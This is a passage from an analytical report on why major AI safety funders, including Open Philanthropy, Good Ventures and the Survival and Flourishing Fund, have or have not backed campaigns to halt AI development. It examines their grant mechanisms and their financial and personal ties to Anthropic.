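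He also thought it more important that people did the advocacy they were good at, and did it well, than that everyone worked on whichever kind looked most valuable on paper. He was keen on people with long experience of Congress meeting its staff, and on veterans of animal welfare campaigns using their methods on AI. He was very nervous about winning quickly with bad arguments, and noted that Congress had already complained about the rigour of AI safety research, though he disputed most of its examples. He objected to one of ControlAI's arguments, that companies' voluntary safety policies were counterproductive. He thought the group should have called them insufficient, because calling them counterproductive could discourage companies from adopting any.

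PauseAI Global thinks the worry about clumsy amateurs misunderstands what a movement does. In its view, ordinary members show that voters care, while policy specialists argue the case. The group cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement impresses politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A badly written letter still adds to the numbers, and experienced volunteers can handle the meetings where worthiness matters.

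The reply is partly right, but PauseAI Global's own methods weaken it. The group says representatives notice when constituents take time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. Yet its online tool lets supporters send a personalized email in under a minute, and a legislator who knows this may treat the emails as a weak sign of commitment. Its first coordinated campaign produced thousands of emails across 14 countries, probably several hundred per country on average. Tilly's account also does not address the worry about credibility, since a politician can believe that voters care and still think they are wrong.

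### Costs beyond the money

In the 2024 online discussion of Good Ventures' decision to leave several small causes, Moskovitz described the demands of grantmaking beyond money, including energy, attention and the work of defending grants. He never mentioned a pause or a halt group, so applying his reasons to them is an inference.

A participant had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna disliked grants that harmed their public reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that might cause them more problems. Moskovitz said this was basically right, but that he thought such grants also hurt effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible that has shaped much of AI safety. For instance, research on the moral status of digital minds could lead people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, when that is only one of many ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

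He objected when other participants thought he was talking about public relations. He had agreed with the guess because of the part after the "or", which he read as going beyond reputation. He complained that people kept ignoring what he had written about other costs, and asked them to quote him rather than paraphrase. One participant thought the misreading was understandable because his comments had been short and open to several interpretations.

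Moskovitz said, "I care about where I believe my responsibility lies". He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He considered his energy finite and spent some of it on nearly every cause he funded, which was harder when he lacked conviction. He accepted some stress, such as anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work. But he lacked conviction about insect welfare grants, which were small, because after long thought he was still not convinced that they were better than helping chickens, cows or pigs.

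By this account, a donor will put up with controversy for a cause he believes in, so what matters for halt groups is whether Moskovitz believes in a halt. The best evidence is Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025. He said that the effective altruists who wanted a pause were "just a particular subgroup", and added, "I'm not on that letter". He probably meant the 2023 letter, since the call to prohibit superintelligence appeared twelve days after the interview. He said Open Philanthropy had been more measured.

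Moskovitz told Stratechery that AI technologies were really dangerous, that he expected something pretty bad to happen, and that the industry would get further by slowing down. He had also come to see many proposed solutions as naive, because competition pushes companies to connect their systems to the internet and release them without controls. A halt campaigner could accept all of this and conclude that only governments can stop the race, but Moskovitz had not publicly drawn that conclusion.

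Showing that a protest movement is cost-effective would not remove this obstacle, because the donor would still have to answer for the movement, but having more donors might. Moskovitz, who wanted more funders in the field anyway, had said that sharing such work would spread the risk and the effort of persuading critics and defending decisions. He added that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, and that his power over the field came from the lack of other donors. He applied this only to the unusual causes, since other donors were already joining Good Ventures elsewhere.

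### Whether a campaign can win a halt

PauseAI Global says that among the strongest objections to its work are that public opinion has little influence on a decision like pausing AI and that a pause is unachievable. It says doubts about the value of public support are fairly common in AI safety, but it does not attribute them to any funder. The doubts that people close to Open Philanthropy have published are about political will.

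In 2023 Karnofsky thought too few people would join a coalition for the kind of pause he preferred. Some found the risks far-fetched. Others took them seriously but expected safety work to keep up, partly because researchers learn more from stronger models. Still others thought the risks were small and cared more about America's lead. He believed all these people could support responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which an AI company publishes its own if-then commitments. He did not think RSPs were enough, but he hoped agreement on conditional pauses would lead to regulation, which he thought should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules.

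That did not happen the way he hoped. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new RSP that moved away from binding commitments. Karnofsky led the work on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also said the old policy had given it a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

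Karnofsky explained the change in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In the comments, he said that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of what he and many others had hoped for. He admitted that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable, but he saw the lack of will as an even stronger reason to turn away from "pause now" movements. He credited the if-then approach with some effect on companies and on law, but thought policies aimed explicitly at slowing AI had made no progress. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI developers contain elements similar to the if-then approach.

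A critic in the thread disagreed. He said political will was about where he had expected it to be in 2023, or slightly better. He had preferred to tell policymakers plainly that AI was moving too fast, and to press for measures that would slow it, such as making companies liable for harm or restricting new data centres. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had instead gone into evaluations and if-then commitments, though others in the thread thought this was too high. If he is even roughly right, it is hard to conclude much from the failure of direct campaigns, because few people were paying for them.

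Another commenter complained that Anthropic treated political will as outside its control, when its leaders could build it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky assessed political will before company heads agreed in September 2026 to "pace the frontier," though that agreement falls far short of a halt.

PauseAI Global makes a similar argument about everyone else, saying that the belief that nobody can stop the race is one of the main reasons nobody tries, so the belief is self-fulfilling. This is a good argument about governments that would stop if they expected others to, but it doesn't apply to a government that would rather race whatever the others do. Such a government would need inspections and the threat of penalties. PauseAI Global itself thinks that some leaders feel trapped in the race, while others are reckless and will need a treaty to bind them.

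China matters most here. PauseAI Global points out that leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed international warnings about catastrophic risk, and that China added loss of control to the risks in its official AI safety framework in 2025. It also mentions reports that the Chinese government is preparing to spend $295 billion on data centres. The group wants to show each country that people elsewhere would support a halt, but by mid-2026 it had no organized presence in Asia.

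PauseAI Global's argument about public opinion, like its whole strategy, relies on the idea that politicians who already agree will act once voters press them. The remark it cites from a member of the European Parliament shows how this could work, but not that she would have acted with more public support or that enough other governments would have followed.

PauseAI Global does not claim that a movement would be enough. It lists five conditions for an international pause and thinks it can help with three of them: a visible public mandate, political will in several major powers, and the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action. It leaves the other two, agreement among elites and a technical plan for enforcing the pause, mostly to others. It notes that governments reached earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them,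 but thinks the commercial and political incentives to continue are much stronger for AI.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, is more than 80% confident that with ten times the money the group could build a large and effective movement in under two years. He treats whether such a movement would decide the outcome as a separate question, and he gives no probability for a treaty. A funder who thinks a treaty has a one-in-a-thousand chance could accept his estimate and still refuse to fund PauseAI.

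PauseAI Global's best answer to that funder is that an organized public would help pass any serious safety law, whether or not governments agree to a pause. If so, PauseAI looks cheap compared with other ways of getting safety laws passed. But the public would still be demanding a pause, so a funder who gave for this reason would still have to accept the risk of a partial pause.

### What a rejected applicant suspects

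Elmore has a different explanation for why Open Philanthropy would not support a pause. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that in 2023 the funder gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring one as a policy or a subject for advocacy. She alleges that the people she dealt with lied to her because they served Anthropic's interests. She gives no direct evidence in that passage for this reading of their motives.

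Open Philanthropy does not appear to have replied directly to this allegation, but its staff have answered related ones. When someone accused the organization of pressing groups not to disturb the status quo, tlevin said that none of the people working on AI there felt good about the status quo. He added that staff had spent time finding signatories for the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, which he considered disruptive and useful. But he confirmed that people, including some without grants, often asked staff what they thought of their plans, and that staff told them if an idea seemed counterproductive. An organizer considering a halt campaign could therefore be discouraged without ever applying for money.

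Karnofsky disclosed at the top of *We're Not Ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. A reader with similar views on the risks asked how much this explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause. He gives a reason that people without such ties could share, but the post cannot show how much the ties influenced him.

### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

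Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving has publicly withdrawn any of these reasons, but their leaders now expect very powerful AI sooner than they once did. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger admitted underestimating AI progress and wrote that he had once doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or tractable as they thought. He did not mention a pause. Faster progress makes a halt more urgent, but it also leaves less time to build a movement and negotiate a treaty.

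Moskovitz also expects powerful AI soon, and told Stratechery that this was part of why he stepped down as chief executive of Asana, his software company. He said he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had lacked the time to argue his side. Now that he has more time, his doubts about a pause may matter more.

The clearest revision came from Karnofsky, who by 2026 was no longer a funder and worked at Anthropic. In 2023 he wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. In the 2026 exchange he said that, with hindsight, a global pause in 2023 would have been bad compared with one at about the point where Anthropic's original RSP would have called for it. He thought the early pause would have denied researchers many chances to learn from better models and done almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

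The critic answered that he had never thought a short pause in those years would be useful in itself, only that it would have made later pauses easier. Ideally, he would have stopped development at about the level of ability he expected AI to reach in early 2027. But since a global agreement was unlikely within a year, he thought campaigners should ask governments to stop development as soon as possible.

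## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money

SFF's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who, unlike Moskovitz, helped publish the 2023 letter calling for a pause. SFF also differs from Coefficient Giving in letting each member of a panel of outside assessors, called recommenders, steer part of the money separately. A group campaigning for a halt may therefore need to persuade only one recommender rather than most of the panel.

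### The S-Process

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, developed the S-process with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. The "S" stands for simulation, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, given through a Berkeley charity. It gave $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to yearly totals that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

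SFF used to convene six recommenders for each round, but the 2024 and 2025 rounds had twelve. In earlier rounds, Tallinn picked candidates with varied views, mixed newcomers with people who had served before, and made the final selection partly at random. Recommenders read the applications, declare their conflicts of interest and meet several times.

Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at each level of funding. Economists call this a marginal utility function. It usually slopes downwards, because a small group's first $100,000 might pay for its only full-time organizer, while its fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office. Tallinn draws similar curves showing how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar.

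A computer program then simulates what would happen if Tallinn delegated his money on those terms. In outline, it spends each recommender's share a little at a time on the applicant that recommender most values funding, given what each has already received. Recommenders see the results, argue, revise their curves and run the simulation again. At the end, Tallinn can adjust the amounts.

The method generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). A recommender who thinks a grant is a mistake cannot block it but may publicly disown it, and SFF then marks the grant with an asterisk. Two grants in the 2025 announcement have asterisks.

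### An invented example

Suppose Tallinn lets three recommenders direct $300,000 each. Anna thinks the first $200,000 for a halt group would do 10 units of good per dollar and that further money would achieve nothing. Her second choice is an alignment lab, at 6 units. Ben and Carla value the halt group at zero. Ben's favourite is a training programme and Carla's is a policy institute, and each would do 8 units of good per dollar for up to $300,000.

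The program allocates $200,000 of Anna's money to the halt group and the other $100,000 to the laboratory. Ben's and Carla's money all goes to their own favourites. The halt group receives more than a fifth of the $900,000, although it would have lost a majority vote two to one and received nothing. Ben and Carla can try to change Anna's mind, but they can't veto her choice. If Tallinn had given Anna control of only $50,000, the group would have received all of it.

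Now suppose all three recommenders mildly support the halt group, valuing it at 5 units per dollar, but each has a different favourite that they value at 8 units per dollar and that has room for $300,000. The whole budget goes to the favourites. The halt group got more money when one recommender admired it and two were sceptical, even though its average rating has risen from 3.3 to 5.

In 2024 and 2025, SFF partly corrected for this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary panel member whose curves are the average of everyone else's. In the second case, a favourite that only its champion values averages just 2.7 units, so the synthetic recommender would fund the halt group first. It directed about 9% of the recommended money in 2024 and 10% in 2025, so a group with moderate support from the whole panel could get some money, but usually much less than a group with one determined champion.

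### The Freedom and Fairness Tracks

In the second half of 2024, SFF added two smaller panels of three recommenders each, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, alongside its Main Track. Applicants could ask to be considered for either or both, and recommenders on any track could back applicants from outside it. SFF kept both tracks in 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 it added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

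The budgets were flexible. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but it recommended $13.99 million, almost as much as the Main Track's $14.97 million. The Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than expected.

The amount recommended for MIRI varied greatly by track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that all of the $54,000 recommended for MIRI in 2024 came from the Freedom Track. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, its largest recommendation that year, and the Main Track recommended $46,000. The Fairness Track and the synthetic recommender recommended nothing for MIRI in either year.

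Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI. SFF did not explain in its announcement how it handled their conflict of interest, but the Main Track contributed little to MIRI's grant, which suggests that their presence did not bring MIRI much money. The Freedom Track's members were Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and an anonymous third person. No recommender publicly disowned the grant. As in Anna's case, MIRI could have received its $1.6 million even if few of the twelve recommenders were keen on it.

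### Speculation grants

An S-Process round takes months, so SFF also lets about 40 people, called speculators, approve faster grants on their own judgment, using money from Tallinn. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* put their combined budget at about $20 million in February 2025, up from $4 million when the program began.

Only applicants who receive a speculation grant are guaranteed consideration by the recommenders in the main process. SFF deducts the grant from whatever the recommenders later award, but if they award less, the applicant keeps the full speculation grant. The Center for AI Safety had received $433,911 this way and kept it all when the 2025 recommenders awarded $289,000.

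Speculators have an incentive to predict what the recommenders will like. SFF gives the example of Alice, who spends $50,000 of her $200,000 budget on one organization. The recommenders later judge that grant to be worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best grant in the round. Tallinn decides to pay back three dollars for each dollar of value, so Alice gets $99,000 and her budget becomes $249,000. If the recommenders had seen no value in the grant, her budget would have been $150,000. She can fund groups they will probably reject, but her budget shrinks each time she does.

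Groups that campaign to halt AI development have sympathizers at this stage. The public list of speculators includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligent AI. So a halt group could probably reach the recommenders, but the speculators who backed it would lose budget if no recommender supported it.

### Matching pledges

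Since 2025, SFF has made some of its awards conditional on other people giving. An applicant that asks for a matching pledge chooses a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each dollar raised elsewhere. SFF hopes the pledges will attract more donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. In 2025, pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the recommended money.

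Agreeing to a matching pledge improves an applicant's standing in the simulation, because the program counts the good that the outside donations would do. A lower matching rate brings in more outside money for each of Tallinn's dollars, but it makes the pledge harder to collect. GovAI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar for its $696,000 pledge, so it has to raise about $2.8 million to receive all of it. A group with many loyal small donors might benefit from this arrangement, but it would be risky for a new protest group with few donors.

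MIRI chose a one-to-one matching rate and a deadline of 31 December 2025. SFF's announcement divides its award to MIRI into a pledge of $1,392,000 and a speculation grant of $215,000, but its public grant list marks the entire $1,607,000 as matching money. MIRI used the larger figure in its appeal, so the calculation below does too.

A match is counterfactual if the funder would really keep the money without the outside donations. On that test, MIRI's pledge looks genuine. A person who worked part-time for SFF wrote during the appeal that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. How much an individual donor added depends on what everybody else gave. If the funder pledges up to *P* at a rate of *r*, other donors give *D* and a new donor gives *g*, the new gift releases

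min(*P*, *r*(*D* + *g*)) − min(*P*, *rD*).

MIRI raised a little over $1.8 million, more than it needed to claim the full pledge, so a $1,000 gift turned out to release no matching money. Without a donor of $500,000, other donations would have come to about $1.3 million, so that gift released about $300,000. But MIRI was far behind its target for much of December, so a small donor could reasonably have expected each dollar to release a matching dollar.

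The value of a released dollar also depends on what Tallinn would otherwise do with it. If he would give it to another AI safety group, a donor who rates that group as highly as MIRI gains nothing from the match. A donor who thinks a halt is the only hope, and expects the money would otherwise go to alignment research, gains nearly the whole dollar.

SFF might have given MIRI an outright grant if MIRI had not asked for a pledge. The part-time worker guessed that this grant would have been smaller, "but not a lot less". If it had been a hypothetical $1.3 million, MIRI would have given up that certain sum for a chance at $1.6 million. Ignoring any donations the match attracted, MIRI would have come out ahead on average only if it could expect to claim more than 81% of the pledge. So although the pledge was real, much of the money may have been available to MIRI without it.

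SFF also tries to attract other donors without offering to match their donations. After the 2025 round, its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed what its recommenders would have funded with more money.

### What Tallinn wants

Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2009, met him, looked for flaws in his arguments and found none. He sent money, and then used his reputation as an entrepreneur to present the same arguments to people who might not listen to Yudkowsky. He told this story in *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, soon after the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published its 2023 letter.

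In the interview he described current AI development as "summon and tame", in which companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a system they do not understand, then examine it and try to control it. He thought this would work only while the systems were not very powerful. He said that people in the laboratories often agreed that they should coordinate and be careful, but never said when. He expected that a pause and a public judgment that these experiments were reckless would give companies a reason to work out how to run them more responsibly and make them easier for outsiders to understand.

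This argument is milder than MIRI's because it relies on companies responding to pressure. Tallinn has since gone further and supported a cap on the computing power developers may use for training, and the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. He has done so while holding shares in AI companies, including Anthropic.

Tallinn's money also supports the hardware and inspections that a halt would need. In the 2024 round for AI chip hardware, which the Future of Life Institute also funded, he gave about $2.7 million to three companies. In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF's operations, offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for setting up inspections in which frontier laboratories check one another for security risks before deployment. Tallinn promised at least $5 million, plus up to another $5 million if other funders contribute $10 million.

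### How far recommenders follow him

Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities, and *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* contains his giving policies and a commitment for 2020 to 2024. SFF treats his priorities as a guide for recommenders, who may depart from them and sometimes do.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the names of successful applicants only. The table below uses that list to show its record since the 2023 letter. The last column covers some of the larger or more ambitious advocacy groups that do not mainly campaign for a halt.

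| S-Process round | Halt groups | Other advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | None | None of the groups below |
| Second half of 2023 | None | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $420,000; Palisade Research, $370,000 |
| 2024 | MIRI, $54,000 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $1,621,000; Palisade Research, $586,000; Center for AI Policy, $288,000; AI Policy Institute, $142,000; Encode, $50,000 |
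| 2025 | MIRI, $1,607,000 | AI Policy Institute, $1,635,000; Palisade Research, $1,133,000; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $772,000; Encode, $516,000 |
| 2026 Main Round | PauseAI Global, $1,497,000; PauseAI Deutschland, $38,000 | Palisade Research, $1,842,000; Humans in Control, $23,000 |

Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers and the public. The AI Policy Institute is best known for opinion polls, and Encode is a youth-led group that lobbies for AI laws. MIRI received $883,000 over two rounds in 2020, when it still did mainly technical research. SFF then gave it no general grant for three years, although it funded other projects that used MIRI as their legal home.

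Halt groups received about 0.3% of the money recommended in 2024, and would probably have received more if recommenders had simply followed Tallinn's public views. But the recommenders' choices do not fully explain this, because Tallinn can also direct money in ways they do not control. He can adjust the final amounts. He can also make a grant himself, as he did in the second half of 2023, when he gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology more than the S-Process had recommended. In 2024, SFF's Initiative Committee, which works outside the S-Process, gave away about $16.6 million of his money. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund received $2.3 million of that and the AI Policy Institute $300,000, but none of the listed grants went to a halt group.

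Tallinn was on the Center for AI Safety's board, according to a December biography from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI (*Jaan TALLINN*, 2023). This tie might help explain his committee's generosity, but the 2024 recommenders also gave the charity and its Action Fund $2.8 million in total, nearly all from the Main Track. Both SFF's panel and its main funder seem to have preferred groups that pursued legislation or demonstrated dangers over groups that demanded a stop.

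ControlAI and PauseAI US have never appeared on SFF's list of grantees, and outsiders can't tell whether they were rejected or never applied. ControlAI's legal form can't fully explain its absence, because the list includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is also a 501(c)(4). Tallinn also gives money outside SFF.

PauseAI Global received its first SFF grant in 2026, $1,017,000 from Tallinn with no matching condition. Excluding matching pledges, it was his fourth-largest award in the round. Halt groups as a whole did not gain from the larger 2026 budget. Their share of the money fell from 4.7% in 2025 to 2.4% in 2026, when MIRI received no general grant. MIRI may not have applied, but the panel's membership also changes regularly, and a group that owes its grant to one or two champions can lose it when they leave.

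Moskovitz paid the other $480,000 of PauseAI Global's award, less than a year after distancing himself from supporters of a pause. In the S-Process, a funder decides which recommenders to trust, so he could have funded PauseAI without being convinced by its case. The process also spares him some of the work of judging and defending each grant, work he had complained about in 2024. Still, the funder always has the final say, so he could have declined this grant.

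## Funders' financial and personal ties to AI companies

Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, thinks Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause for reasons unrelated to whether it would work. Around the end of 2025, in a comment under her post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she alleged that the funder's staff "gave me the runaround bc they want Anthropic to win". Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the companies whose AI development a halt would stop. Elmore does not name the staff she dealt with in 2023 or say what reasons they gave.

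Nobody from Open Philanthropy appears to have answered Elmore. One reader thought ordinary disagreement was a more likely explanation, since people differ about how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research is possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. The reader accepted that incentives could matter but objected that Elmore treated this as settled. She replied that most effective altruists who reject a pause fear losing their reputation with AI companies and access to them, and that they trained for technical research, which brings status. These motives could also apply to funders who own no shares in AI companies.

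Funders could also want Anthropic to win for strategic rather than financial reasons. In *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist...*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong writes that an Anthropic lead would slightly lower the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who believes this might oppose a halt without expecting to profit from it.

The closest thing to an institutional reply came in September 2026, when Smith told Alexander Berger that some people saw Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said, and he added that he did not think his organization had the same personal stakes as the other players. But Smith was asking about the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither mentioned a pause. Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives".

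### The documented ties

Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who in 2023 set out his doubts about a pause, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president. He once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other safety planning. Anthropic had not announced the hire. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, joining in the year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

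When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a policy think tank in 2024, he wrote that the organization would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. A reader replied that the conflict of interest looked more alarming if he would influence national policy, and guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

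Luke Muehlhauser's tie to Anthropic bears more directly on halt groups, because his team handles AI governance grants. He sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, so in 2023 the person responsible for those grants was also a director of a company that a pause would have stopped. Jaan Tallinn had argued for his appointment, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn did not want a seat himself and was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser had earlier run MIRI, when it was still a research institute. The seat therefore began as a safety check on the company, but a director also comes to know the company's leaders and to share responsibility for its success.

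Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and one critic says he did so on Karnofsky's advice. In *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, Coacci (2025) reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have since moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns.

Funders' staff have also moved to Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout", according to her interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry*. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI and disease.

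Some other links that critics list are weaker. In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a forum contributor names Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who have both served on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Bahl runs Evidence Action, a global health charity that has received $200 million from Moskovitz and Tuna, and Shah once worked at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. These links show how small the circle of people around these funders and Anthropic is, but malaria and clean-water grants have no obvious bearing on PauseAI.

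In his 2024 clarification for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser acknowledged that some organizations might prefer funders without its past or present connections to AI companies. A commenter on the post recalled that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a while because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again.

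### How much the shares could matter

In November 2025, the $500 million stake was about 2.5% of the couple's $20 billion fortune, half of which already belonged to their foundation. It was less than they gave away that year. After they put the shares in a nonprofit, they no longer stood to profit personally from them, but a collapse in the price would still leave them less to give.

Suppose a grant of *G* dollars raises the probability of a halt by *d*, and a halt would make a stake of *S* dollars worthless. The expected loss on the stake is *d* × *S*, which equals the grant itself when

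*d* = *G* / *S*.

For a $1 million grant and a $500 million stake, that is 0.2 percentage points. A funder who thinks a protest group has almost no chance of moving governments would put *d* far lower and have very little financial reason to refuse. A funder has a strong financial motive to refuse only if they privately think the campaign might succeed.

As the nonprofit's stake grows, a smaller increase in the chance of a halt is enough for its expected loss to match the grant. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in early 2025 and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. If the nonprofit kept all its shares, they are probably worth several times as much as they were. If they are worth $5 billion, the campaign making a halt 0.02 percentage points more likely would be enough.

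A stake may also change what its owner believes, which this calculation leaves out. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought holding public AI stocks had little effect on the world but worried that it gives the investor a reason to root for a boom and play down the risks. If so, owning the shares could lead a funder to sincerely estimate *d* at nearly zero.

The post recommends that donors focused on humanity's long-term future hold much less Anthropic stock. A large fraction of their combined money is already in it, so when Anthropic does well they all have more to give, and each extra dollar does less good. But the alternatives it suggests are mostly other AI investments, some bought with leverage, which magnifies losses as well as gains. A donor who took this advice would depend less on Anthropic but would still lose heavily if AI development were halted.

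### An investor who wants limits

Tallinn has a similar financial interest but has drawn very different conclusions. He led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round, and had earlier backed DeepMind and served on its board. He told Semafor in April 2023 that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups because he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought the plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the pause letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than its rivals, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing the work it did.

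He has since supported a cap on training compute and given PauseAI Global about $1 million through SFF. Owning Anthropic shares therefore does not by itself make a funder oppose a halt.

Tallinn has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and says Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed similar policies. Before investing in Anthropic, he had a call with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI because he worried that his money would signal approval. He does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He thinks the founders could easily have raised as much elsewhere, though sympathetic investors may have helped them recruit.

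Tallinn and Moskovitz were both large early investors in Anthropic, but they differ in many other ways. Tallinn accepted Yudkowsky's arguments in 2009, long before Anthropic existed, and co-founded the institute that organized the pause letter. Moskovitz relied on Open Philanthropy's professional staff. One of its leaders was married to an Anthropic founder, and another sat on Anthropic's board. If those personal ties shaped Open Philanthropy's decisions, we can learn little about them from Tallinn's example. Sam Bankman-Fried, the other large early investor, cannot serve as a third case because his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, before the halt groups had formed.

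Tallinn is the best-known donor to call for limits, but his case doesn't show that shares have no influence, and someone determined to find bias could find it in his record. Without the shares, he might have given halt groups more, or sooner. A critic told him that investing in a company could make it socially harder to speak out about it later. The critic also thought the priorities he had published for SFF were too soft, because ideas such as certifying data centres would put little pressure on AI companies and might even suit them. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed updating, and passed the criticism on.

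Moskovitz's record does not fit the simplest version of Elmore's charge well. He gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global in 2026, after Anthropic's value had soared for years. If his financial interest were decisive, his support should have become less likely. But by then he had also put his stake in a nonprofit, found more time for his giving and worked through SFF's recommenders, so we cannot tell from this change how much his financial interest mattered.

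### Telling bias from disagreement

Funders would usually turn Elmore down whether they wanted to protect Anthropic or believed a halt campaign would backfire, so a refusal is weak evidence of their motive. Suppose an observer is initially 20% confident that a funder is acting out of loyalty to Anthropic. If loyal funders would refuse 95% of the time and those who sincerely expect the campaign to backfire would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal should raise the observer's confidence only to about 23%.

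Cases in which the two explanations predict different choices would provide better evidence. A funder who wanted Anthropic to win would probably favour rules that burden its rivals more than Anthropic, and would fund criticism of OpenAI more readily than equally good criticism of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy could also publish who recused themselves from AI governance grants in 2023, and Elmore could publish the messages she received. If the reasons in those messages matched what staff were writing privately before anyone proposed funding a pause campaign, that would be strong evidence against the charge that staff lied.

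Open Philanthropy was putting AI money into research before Anthropic existed, including a 2016 grant of about $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its preference for building knowledge over advocacy therefore cannot have begun as a way to protect the company. But Karnofsky was also friends with the Amodeis before they founded Anthropic, so the early grants do not rule out the Amodeis' influence on how he saw the field.

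Open Philanthropy's own evidence consists mostly of criticism that it tolerates or pays for. Muehlhauser called for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. He also wrote that "nearly all" the companies oppose his grantees' policies, which suggests that Anthropic does too. If so, funding those grantees is hard to reconcile with a plan to make Anthropic win. The examples he posted later included tweets, grantees who had served as graders in an assessment and grantees who had signed a joint statement. He called the list a convenience sample, so it shows that such criticism exists but not how common it is or how much of it concerns Anthropic.

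Criticism also does a company less harm than a halt would. Anthropic, which favours stronger regulation than OpenAI does, could lose an argument about reporting rules and keep growing. Open Philanthropy has published no grant to a group trying to stop Anthropic's main work, which would be the strongest test of its independence. The lack of such a grant is consistent with Elmore's account, and equally consistent with the reasons Karnofsky gave for expecting a pause campaign to go wrong.

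### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

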